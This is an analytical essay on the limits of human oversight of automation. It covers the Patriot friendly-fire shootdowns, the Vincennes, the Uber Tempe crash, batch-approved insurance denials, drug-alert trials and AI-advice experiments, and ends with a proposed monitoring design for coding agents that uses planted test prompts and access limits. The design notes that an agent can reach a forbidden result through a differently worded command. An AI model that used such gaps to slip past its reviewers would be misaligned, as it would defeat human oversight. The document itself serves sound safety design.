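The Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, it won't fire until an operator authorises the engagement, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, which puts the operator on the loop. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

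*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army's use of the two modes changed. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost any risk of error was acceptable. Patriot works lower down, in more crowded airspace. Hawley's early studies supported the view that its rules were too "brittle" to handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

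Crews began using Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and the Army left the war confident in the system. It then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), reports that by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default. The guidance now matched what crews had already been doing, so a crew that ran Patriot in automatic mode in 2003 was following it.

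On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet as it returned to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. They checked the track with IFF, an automatic system for identifying friendly aircraft, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

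The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world, although Iraq was the only enemy. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the Patriot crew had no direct link to headquarters and knew little about what else was in the air. The inquiry also criticised the Patriot crew's training, which had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system" but had not focused on how to identify false alarms.

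It is hard to say how much the crew's trust contributed, because everything they could see was consistent with the machine's output. Studying the screen more closely might have made no difference. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but waiting could get a crew killed if the missile were real.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This added a human step to a mode designed without one. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The director either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles,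 and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

The director gave one order and unknowingly authorised something else. The pilots in Olson's research made a similar mistake when they deleted their altitude limits by changing runways. The requirement for human approval held in the sense that nothing fired until a person acted, but the director didn't know which action would count as approval.

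An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do. The reprimand would be an example of Green's point that a human overseer can take the blame for a badly designed arrangement. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then forbade the batteries to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such a rule to be practical. No more ballistic missiles arrived after the Air Force imposed the rule, so it was never tested against one.

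The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a short summary and kept the full report classified. It judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending, at least eight of them successfully. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The board found that the "largely automatic" way of operating Patriot suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for these conditions, and it recommended more operator control. It also blamed the encrypted form of IFF, which had performed very poorly, and weak data links between air defence systems.

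Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends on the denominator. By Hawley's count, two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft, but the rate is about one in 20,000 when measured against all coalition flights. A crew that fired whenever the system reported a missile might therefore have been right most of the time, yet the two shootdowns killed three airmen. Neither figure measures how often crews caught false tracks, which would also require knowing how many they recognised and left alone.

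The sources differ on which mode the Patriot batteries were in. Hawley says the batteries involved in the F-18 shootdown were in automatic. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The British summary doesn't name the mode. It calls the battery "autonomous", meaning that it had no direct links to headquarters, but its account of the crew deciding to launch fits semi-automatic mode better. The accounts are compatible if the battery that shot down the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode and those involved in the F-18 shootdown were in automatic. In that case, human approval failed to prevent the Tornado shootdown, and an improvised safeguard failed to prevent the F-18 one.

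They also differ about the underlying cause. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the shootdowns to how the military acquired and developed the software. It makes the same argument about the destroyer USS John S. McCain's 2017 collision with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues more generally that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in the field.

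The standby order supports this view. Commanders could change a procedure during the campaign, but they couldn't change the software, which gave operators few ways to influence individual engagements in automatic mode. Training is easier to change than software, though, and Hawley reports that the Army revised the content of its training after 2003 without making it much longer. In later tests of Patriot's software, crews still had similar incidents, especially when events departed from the script.

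### The Navy's opposite approach

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air defence system for ships, which has much the same range of modes, including one that fires unless a person intervenes. The Navy puts more trust in people than the Army does. It gives several sailors the job of identifying a radar track, which they can do by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. It also warns sailors in training that the IFF equipment may be malfunctioning. If the Army's trust in automation had been the whole problem, the Navy should have avoided accidents like Patriot's.

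In 1988, the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner with nearly 300 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The crew had the authority and the data to make the right decision, but they misidentified the aircraft under that strain.

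The Patriot crew that hit the Tornado accepted a wrong classification, so telling operators to trust the system less might have helped them. The same advice might have made the Vincennes crew's mistake more likely, because they failed to take in a classification that was correct.

The comparison is a weak test of the two services' policies because it rests on three shootdowns over 15 years, in very different conditions. The training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, so the Navy's caution in it may be a response to the Vincennes shootdown. *Machine Failing* also lists the Vincennes among the accidents that flaws in software development contributed to, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Aegis worked and only the crew failed.

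### A safety driver in Tempe, 2018

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group tested self-driving cars on public roads with a human operator on the loop. The operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to watch the road, keep both hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over if the software made a mistake.

In some emergencies, the design left the operator as the last safeguard. If avoiding a collision required harder braking than the software was allowed to use, the software delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm. If the crash was unavoidable after that second, it did not apply its maximum braking just to reduce the impact. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise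 between the systems.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator. The two entries about Volvo's systems come from a simulation that Volvo ran afterwards.

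| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects the woman but does not identify her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now normally have her in view |
| 2.5 | Volvo's collision warning would have sounded |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking could have stopped the car in time |
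| 1.4 | Volvo's emergency braking would have started |
| 1.2 | Uber's software recognises an imminent collision and holds back its braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | She starts to steer |

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Volvo's warning alone would have left a distracted operator only about half a second to begin full braking. When Volvo simulated its emergency braking with ideal sensors, the car missed the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her path and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

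In practice, the car had little human supervision that evening. The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. On an earlier pass along the same road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time.

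Nothing in the record suggests that she was overloaded or in a hurry. She had driven the route 73 times with the software in control, had never been reprimanded and had received an award for her work a few months earlier. Her job resembled the one the Army's air defence chief described after the Patriot shootdowns, when he asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

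Uber's managers could check for phone use by watching videos from the inward-facing cameras, but they rarely did, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The Tempe centre had 254 operators at the time of the crash, but the share caught doesn't show how common phone use was, because Uber recorded only the checks that found a violation and nobody knows how many videos its managers watched. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a video of this operator before the crash.

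About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars, who sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet that the driver could use alone, and the change allowed the company to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection, because the second person could also spot hazards and was someone whose presence reminded the driver to do her job. The lone operator also now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The NTSB's conclusion is plausible, especially because an operator is less likely to watch a television show beside a colleague, but the investigation had no trial comparing one operator with two.

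The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. The others were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB doesn't assign legal fault, but these findings rank the operator's failure above those of the company that had her work alone.

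It is debatable whether "complacency" is the right word for what she did. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency but also describes one of her long glances as deliberate. Her phone was streaming before the car reached a public road, so her attention didn't just fade during that evening's drive, as attention does in experiments on long watches. She may have learned over 73 uneventful trips that the car didn't need her, or she may have been willing to watch television at the wheel from the start. Videos of her earlier trips might have shown which. The remedy would be to change the job in the first case and the operator in the second, and regular checks would have helped in either.

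When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and kept Volvo's safety systems on. A new camera sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB said only that the second person and the camera began to address the problem.

### Too little time, and too many decisions

An operator described as "under pressure" may have too little time for one decision, like a supervisor who can't work out what is wrong before the harm is irreversible, or too many decisions for the time available, like the drone operator with four aircraft to check. Either problem can occur without the other. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to make a single decision. A clerk with 2,000 forms to sign by the end of the day may have no deadline for any particular form.

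Hiring more reviewers helps when each reviewer has too many decisions to make. It does not help when there is too little time for a single decision, and may make that problem worse if the reviewers have to confer. Earlier detection, for example, or actions that people can undo can provide that time. The laboratory experiments with timers mostly imitate the shortage of time for a single decision, although a participant who has to get through as many puzzles as possible in 20 minutes also experiences some pressure from volume.

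Patriot's automatic mode made sense mainly against a saturation attack, in which so many missiles arrive together that operators who insisted on approving each engagement, or kept overriding the system, would be overwhelmed. Hawley still defends its use in that case. In 2003, however, crews used it in a campaign with few engagements, which came one at a time over 30 days, while many friendly aircraft were flying.

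In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors were supposed to be the humans in the loop. Many US states expect a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and Cigna's denials needed a doctor's signature. But according to ProPublica, software picked out claims in which the treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

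At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours to review. At two minutes each, they would take 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months. Unlike an incoming missile, each claim could have waited for a doctor, so the shortage of time came from how many doctors Cigna assigned. Asking doctors to read more carefully would have achieved little at that volume.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the process sped up payment for routine claims and didn't deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. Policyholders in California sued in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead without deciding whether their claims were true. The speed of the reviews is strong evidence that the doctors weren't exercising medical judgment on each claim, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong. If the software was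 only comparing codes on a list, most of the mismatches may have been real, but a doctor can't tell from a code whether a particular patient needed the test.

In April 2024, during the war in Gaza, *+972 Magazine* and Local Call quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system had marked as a militant, often just to check that the target was a man, before authorising a strike. They also described constant demands for more targets. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The report rests on the officers' testimony, and outsiders have no logs to check either account. If the officers are right, humans approved the strikes, but 20 seconds was too short to check the system's basis for marking someone as a militant.

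### Why failures can't give a catch rate

An accident of this kind requires two failures: the machine makes an error and the person doesn't stop it. If the machine makes *E* dangerous errors and people catch a share *c* of them, then

number of accidents = *E* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose there are 1,000 errors, each of which will cause an accident unless an overseer catches it. Overseers who catch 99% of them leave ten accidents, and overseers who catch 10% leave 900. In both cases, every accident file describes a person who failed to intervene, so someone who read only the files would conclude that human oversight never works, even if it had prevented 990 of the 1,000 accidents.

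Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Some operators may well have braked for a pedestrian whom the software had misjudged. Calculating the share of software errors that operators caught would require counting these takeovers, determining which were necessary, and comparing them with the errors that operators missed, including those that caused no harm.

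A single case can still refute a general claim. The F-18 shootdown shows that a weapon can be unsafe even if it can't fire until a person acts, and the Tempe crash shows that a trained driver at the wheel may not be watching. Cases can also reveal mechanisms that no experimenter thought to test, such as an order to prepare that the software treats as permission to fire.

Hawley writes that human-factors specialists like himself are very good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make with an automated system, but very weak at predicting when or how often. He warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and says an investigator of the 2003 shootdowns later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is Hawley's own account, and a prediction without a date or a rate is hard to prove wrong. The Army could measure the error rate in its operational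 tests of Patriot if the testers recorded every false track they presented to a crew, including those the crew refused to fire on.

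## Trials of designs meant to keep review attentive

Designers can try to keep reviewers attentive by changing which prompts reviewers see, what they do before answering, or how often they do the work themselves. Hospitals have tried the first approach on a large scale by showing fewer drug alerts and making the serious ones stand out.

### Fewer prompts, ranked by severity

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to detect dangerous drug combinations. One centre's software ranked alerts by severity and blocked any order that triggered the most severe kind, while the other's presented all alerts alike. Together, the centres produced 71,350 alerts over a year. Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the centre that ranked them and 10% at the other.

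Doctors complied with 100% of the most severe alerts at the centre where the software ranked alerts, and with 34% at the centre where it didn't. The ranking software gave doctors no choice but to comply with these alerts, so the 100% doesn't show that they were paying attention. Moderately severe alerts are a better test, and doctors complied with 29% of those with ranking and 10% without it. The two centres had different doctors and patients, so ranking may not account for the whole difference.

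Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston moved away from tiered drug-interaction alerts when it replaced its records software in May 2015 (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018, *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*). The old software blocked the most dangerous drug combinations, asked for a reason before allowing moderately dangerous ones, and mentioned minor ones in a line of text that needed no response. The new software interrupted the doctor for all three and marked severity only by colour, icon and label. It also held the alerts until the doctor signed the orders, and one click could then override them all.

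With the new software, interruptions for drug interactions rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. Acceptance of moderately severe alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%, and doctors accepted only 8.4% of the most severe ones, which the old software had not let them refuse. The new software warned about many more drug pairs, and doctors were surely right to override some of the extra alerts. But acceptance also fell for the same drug pairs. For example, acceptance of the alert about combining the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the blood thinner warfarin fell from 31.7% to 17.9%.

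The following March, the hospital hid the least severe alerts, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%, although removing harmless prompts should make the rest more worth reading, as in the earlier calculation with a filter. One reason may be that medication alerts of all kinds fell much less, from about 35 per 100 orders to 28. Wright and colleagues also suggest that doctors who have lost trust in alerts may not regain it just because there are fewer. They think the timing of the alerts and the weak contrast between severe and minor ones probably mattered more than the number.

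Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore had a similar experience in 2014, when it stopped showing alerts of intermediate severity. According to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019), the share of orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and acceptance rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. This rise may not reflect more attention. Among orders with a single interaction alert, doctors accepted 2.1% (398 of 19,217) before the change and 3.9% (175 of 4,461) after it. If they had always accepted 3.9% of the severe alerts and 1.5% of the intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have produced the same rise without any change in behaviour. Doctors also did not give the spare attention to other warnings, since acceptance of drug-allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

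*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review, describes a trial of 9,887 patients with a more encouraging result. Doctors saw only the alerts most relevant to intensive care, and patients received 12% to 14% fewer high-risk drug combinations. This is a better measure than alert acceptance because it reflects what patients received. But few trials in this field are rigorous. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that only 2 of 13 randomised trials had concealed which group the next participant would join.

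The usefulness of ranking alerts also depends on which ones get the top rank. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as "very severe". When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. A single combination of blood thinners caused half the alerts. If a coding agent put a red label on every command containing `rm`, its users would probably learn to ignore red labels.

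Taking away the override works better, but it can delay treatment. Researchers in Philadelphia tested an alert that nearly blocked doctors from combining warfarin with an antibiotic. Penn Medicine reports that clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of these alerts, against 13.5% in the control group. The alert fired 194 times, so it led to about 85 more dropped orders than usual practice would have. After six months, the university's review board stopped the trial because four patients had received one of the drugs late, although none came to harm. A block therefore needs a bypass for the cases its rule gets wrong, but people may come to use the bypass by reflex if it is quick and easy.

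### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing changes what a person does before answering a prompt, without changing the number of prompts. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports results from 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it missed that ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

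The researchers tested three forcing designs. In the first, people made their own choice and could revise it after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they had to click a button to see it. The comparison designs showed the suggestion immediately.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
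| Right ingredient removed, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice followed | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but when the AI was wrong, people still did far worse than if they had never seen its suggestion. The overall score barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the table implies that when it was right, people removed the right ingredient from about 72% of meals if they saw its suggestion at once, and 67% with forcing. This five-point difference may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing made people reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

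If forcing had the same effect on approval prompts, users would refuse 19 more of every 100 dangerous commands and 5 more of every 100 harmless ones. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, forcing would be worthwhile only if missing a dangerous command did at least 260 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. Losing a production database could easily do that much harm, unlike losing `build-old`.

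People also found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted or liked their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose prompts by user ratings could end up with the least protective ones. People who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to benefit more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, it raised their rate of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose only from 3% to 6%. Buçinca and colleagues also excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate, so the results leave out careless people, on whom an employer would especially want a forcing design to work.

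The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show how much judging before seeing the advice contributed. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, people under time pressure followed less of the flawed advice if they had answered before seeing it, which gives some support for judging first.

### When judging first did not help

The evidence against judging first comes from *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its recommendations so that 90% were right for the first ten sounds, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten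 and none for the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half classified the sound first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, when the group that classified the sound first scored 52% and the group that saw the recommendation first scored 65%.

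Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%. Yet in the group that judged first, participants' first answers did not become significantly less accurate over the 40 sounds. These participants were replacing correct answers with the AI's wrong ones. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants, three in each group, mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% reported a decline.

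The result suggests that judging first didn't protect these participants, but it isn't strong enough to show that judging first does harm. The two groups' scores followed significantly different paths over the four blocks, but scores within each group varied widely. By a rough calculation from that spread, a gap of 13 points in the last block would arise by chance about one time in 11 if the order made no difference.

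What the researchers told the doctors about the AI may explain why they gave way to it. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly on her own, believes the AI classifies 96% correctly, and assumes that their errors are unrelated. The probability that she is right and the AI is wrong is then 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, and the probability of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.192. When they disagree, the odds are six to one in favour of the AI, so giving way is the sensible response to any single disagreement.

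The number of disagreements should have warned her, however.

| AI's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten sounds |
|---|---|
| 96%, as the researchers claimed | 2.2 |
| 90%, first block | 2.6 |
| 60%, second block | 4.4 |
| 50%, third block | 5.0 |
| 0%, last block | 8.0 |

If the AI really were 96% accurate, she would disagree with it on at least eight of ten sounds in fewer than one in 5,000 sets. But someone who thinks about one patient at a time may never add up the disagreements, or may blame herself for them. Schlicker and colleagues found that participants who judged first lost confidence in their own initial answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI. They tentatively suggest that the stated accuracy led participants to question their own judgment instead of the AI's.

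People don't keep this count, but software easily could if it had a record of what each doctor thought before seeing the AI's answer. Having doctors judge first provides that record, so judging first may be more useful for detecting a failing system than for protecting the current patient. The hospital would have to act on the count, which fits Schlicker and colleagues' view that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect such shifts.

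The two studies also differed in how easily people could check the AI. Someone looking at a plate of food can see that the AI has missed the bread, and the AI in the meal experiment gave reasons that people could examine. The heart-sound AI said only "normal" or "abnormal". Participants could replay the sound, but many may not have been sure what they were hearing, and forcing people to think helps only if they reach an answer they are willing to defend.

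The studies also had different aims. The meal experiment mixed good and bad suggestions at a steady rate, while the heart-sound experiment tested whether people would notice a change. The heart-sound experiment was small, and its blocks came in a fixed order, so tiredness could have contributed to the fall in accuracy. But tiredness can't explain why the AI's advice made final answers worse than first answers. A trial that gave doctors the same heart sounds with and without the claim of 96% accuracy would show how much that claim mattered.

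Asking users to judge before they see the AI's output is also hard to do with approval prompts, because a user can't decide on a command she hasn't seen. But she can say beforehand what she expects the agent to change, and the software can compare her answer with what the command would do.

### Planted errors at work

Airport security uses planted errors outside the laboratory. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. The airport can then estimate how often screeners catch weapons during ordinary shifts, with the usual queues and distractions. It can't get this estimate from records of passengers and alarms.

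The estimate applies only to threats like the ones in the pictures. A screener who has seen the same inserted pistol many times may recognise the picture rather than the weapon, and may still miss a bomb in an unfamiliar shape. Similarly, a company that tested a coding agent's reviewers only by planting `rm` commands would learn little about whether they could spot a script that sends passwords to a stranger.

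A few planted errors also give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If she catches three of five, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Mitchell and colleagues, who call planted errors "canaries", suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But a good reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors and sees two per shift will miss at least one in 36% of her shifts. A break after a single miss disrupts little work, but retraining should wait until there is a pattern of misses.

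Planting errors may also change the catch rate being measured. In the earlier calculation about rare targets, the odds that a suspicious-looking command was dangerous were only about 1 to 50. If the company also plants a dangerous-looking command among every 50 prompts, the odds that a suspicious-looking command is either dangerous or planted rise to about 2 to 5, which gives the reviewer much more reason to stop and look. Her catch rate is therefore probably higher while the company is planting errors, and a company that measured for a month and then stopped could not count on the rate staying as high.

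### Returning the task to the person

Planted errors give a reviewer more to find but no practice at the underlying work. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating overseers between versions of the same task with and without AI. In support, they cite a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy on how temporarily returning an automated task to its operator affects monitoring. A period of manual work interrupts a long, uneventful watch and reminds the operator what normal operation looks like. It is unclear whether it would also help someone who answers a stream of approval prompts, since she has too much to respond to rather than too little.

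In the 2025 colonoscopy study, doctors' unaided detection of adenomas fell by about a fifth after their clinics introduced AI, even though they still did some examinations without it. If the fall was due to lost skill, occasional unaided work was not enough to prevent that loss.

The study couldn't separate lost skill from other causes. A better trial would randomly assign clinics to different amounts of unaided work and compare their detection rates a year later. This would test whether relying on AI erodes skill and whether regular unaided work preserves it.

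Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging every case before seeing the AI's answer may help to preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes more time. The doctor would still do part of the task dozens of times a day. Their experiment was too short to test this, but the possible benefit could give a hospital reason to keep the practice even if it doesn't catch more errors straight away.

### Measures for organisations

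Mitchell and colleagues collect many such measures in an inventory for developers and the organisations that deploy agents, but their position paper reports no trial of the inventory. The table lists the main proposals and the evidence for each.

| Proposal | Example for a coding agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | The user records her expectation before seeing the command | Mixed results in other tasks |
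| Questions at high-stakes moments | The prompt asks what assumption the approval rests on | No trial reported |
| Batch review | The user reviews all the changes for one feature together | No trial reported |
| Monitoring of approvals | A manager learns when review times fall but approval rates don't | No trial reported |
| Monitoring of requests for information | Software notes whether users ask for more detail as the stakes rise | New proposal, untested |
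| Monitoring of the agent's style | Software notes whether the agent's summaries become more confident as users tire | New proposal, untested |
| Planted errors | A false command appears among the real ones | Measures the catch rate; no trial reported of whether it raises it |
| Breaks, shifts and rotation | Another reviewer takes over after two hours | The 1996 experiment on monitoring; no trial with agents reported |
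| Skill practice | Developers regularly write code without AI | No trial reported |
| Separate roles and better incentives | The reviewer doesn't gain from approval or have a speed target | No trial reported |

Some of these designs could backfire. A question that appears in every high-stakes prompt is also a repeated signal, and a user in a hurry may learn to type "looks fine". Batch review lets people see how related changes fit together, but the Boston hospital's software also showed alerts in a batch, and doctors could dismiss them all with one click. Batching may work better when the items belong together and the person has to respond to each one.

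Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge problems with monitoring. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to rate staff. People also adapt to what their employer measures. A reviewer who knows that short review times count against her can open a prompt, answer an email and then approve the prompt unread. A test that uses planted errors is harder to game in this way, because the easiest way to find the errors is to read the prompts.

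Still, the argument for the organisational measures is good, because a tired reviewer may not notice that she is tired, and reminders to concentrate rely on the attention she has lost. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotations and planted errors don't depend on her judgement in the moment, so they can keep working while it declines.

### A worked design for a coding agent

Suppose a software company is deciding how its developers should supervise coding agents. The evidence favours showing people few prompts, making them stop and think only when a decision is serious, and measuring the result. The design below sends each action along one of three routes, with an automated check in the middle much like the one in auto mode. Nobody has tested the design as a whole, and its numbers are illustrative.

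| Route | Actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Runs freely | Reading files, editing files that version control tracks, moving files to a trash folder that keeps them for a week | The user can undo the action |
| Checked by machine | Shell commands, scripts, new packages, web requests | There are too many for a person to read |
| Waits for a person | Changing production data, overwriting shared project history, sending credentials outside the company, deleting files permanently | The harm would be serious, and the work can wait |

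The agent can move `build-old` to the trash folder without asking anyone, and the user then has a week to notice a mistake. The company enforces the routes by limiting the agent's access rather than by checking the wording of commands, because an agent can often achieve a forbidden result with a different command. The agent's sandbox contains no production password. When a reviewer approves a change to the production database, the software grants access for that one change.

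Before seeing such a change, the reviewer enters a rough estimate of how many records she expects it to affect. The prompt then shows the actual number, a few examples, and the age of the latest tested backup. If she expected about 40 records and the command would delete 4,000, the change stays blocked until a second person has looked at it. Software makes this comparison because, as the heart-sound experiment suggests, a reviewer who notices the discrepancy might assume that the agent is right. In an emergency, a colleague on call can release a blocked change within minutes, to avoid the kind of delay that ended the Philadelphia trial.

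Four reviewers share the prompts that need a person's answer. Each answers about 20 on a quiet day and about 60 on a busy one. The company wants to know whether they still catch dangerous changes late in a busy shift, so it plants two false prompts for each reviewer on every busy day, one placed at random among the first 20 prompts and the other among the last 20. Each shows a dangerous change in place of the real one, as in Anthropic's experiment. Approving it does nothing, and the software immediately tells the reviewer that it was a test, then shows the real prompt.

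After 25 busy days, the company has 100 early results and 100 late ones. Suppose the reviewers caught 80 of the early errors and 60 of the late ones. The drop of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Differences between reviewers can't explain it, because each reviewer saw as many early errors as late ones. The result describes these four people, so a company with other reviewers would need its own figures.

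The drop could still come from the hour of the day rather than the number of prompts, so the company also plants an error in the last hour of quiet shifts. If reviewers catch 80% of these errors, long hours alone are not the problem, and the company can cap the number of prompts per reviewer. If they catch only 60%, shorter shifts are more likely to help.

A reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting every change, so a senior developer also rechecks a random sample of rejections and counts how many of the changes were sound. Reviewers know that the tests happen but not when. Their managers see only the team's results, which limits surveillance and leaves no reviewer with a personal score to protect.

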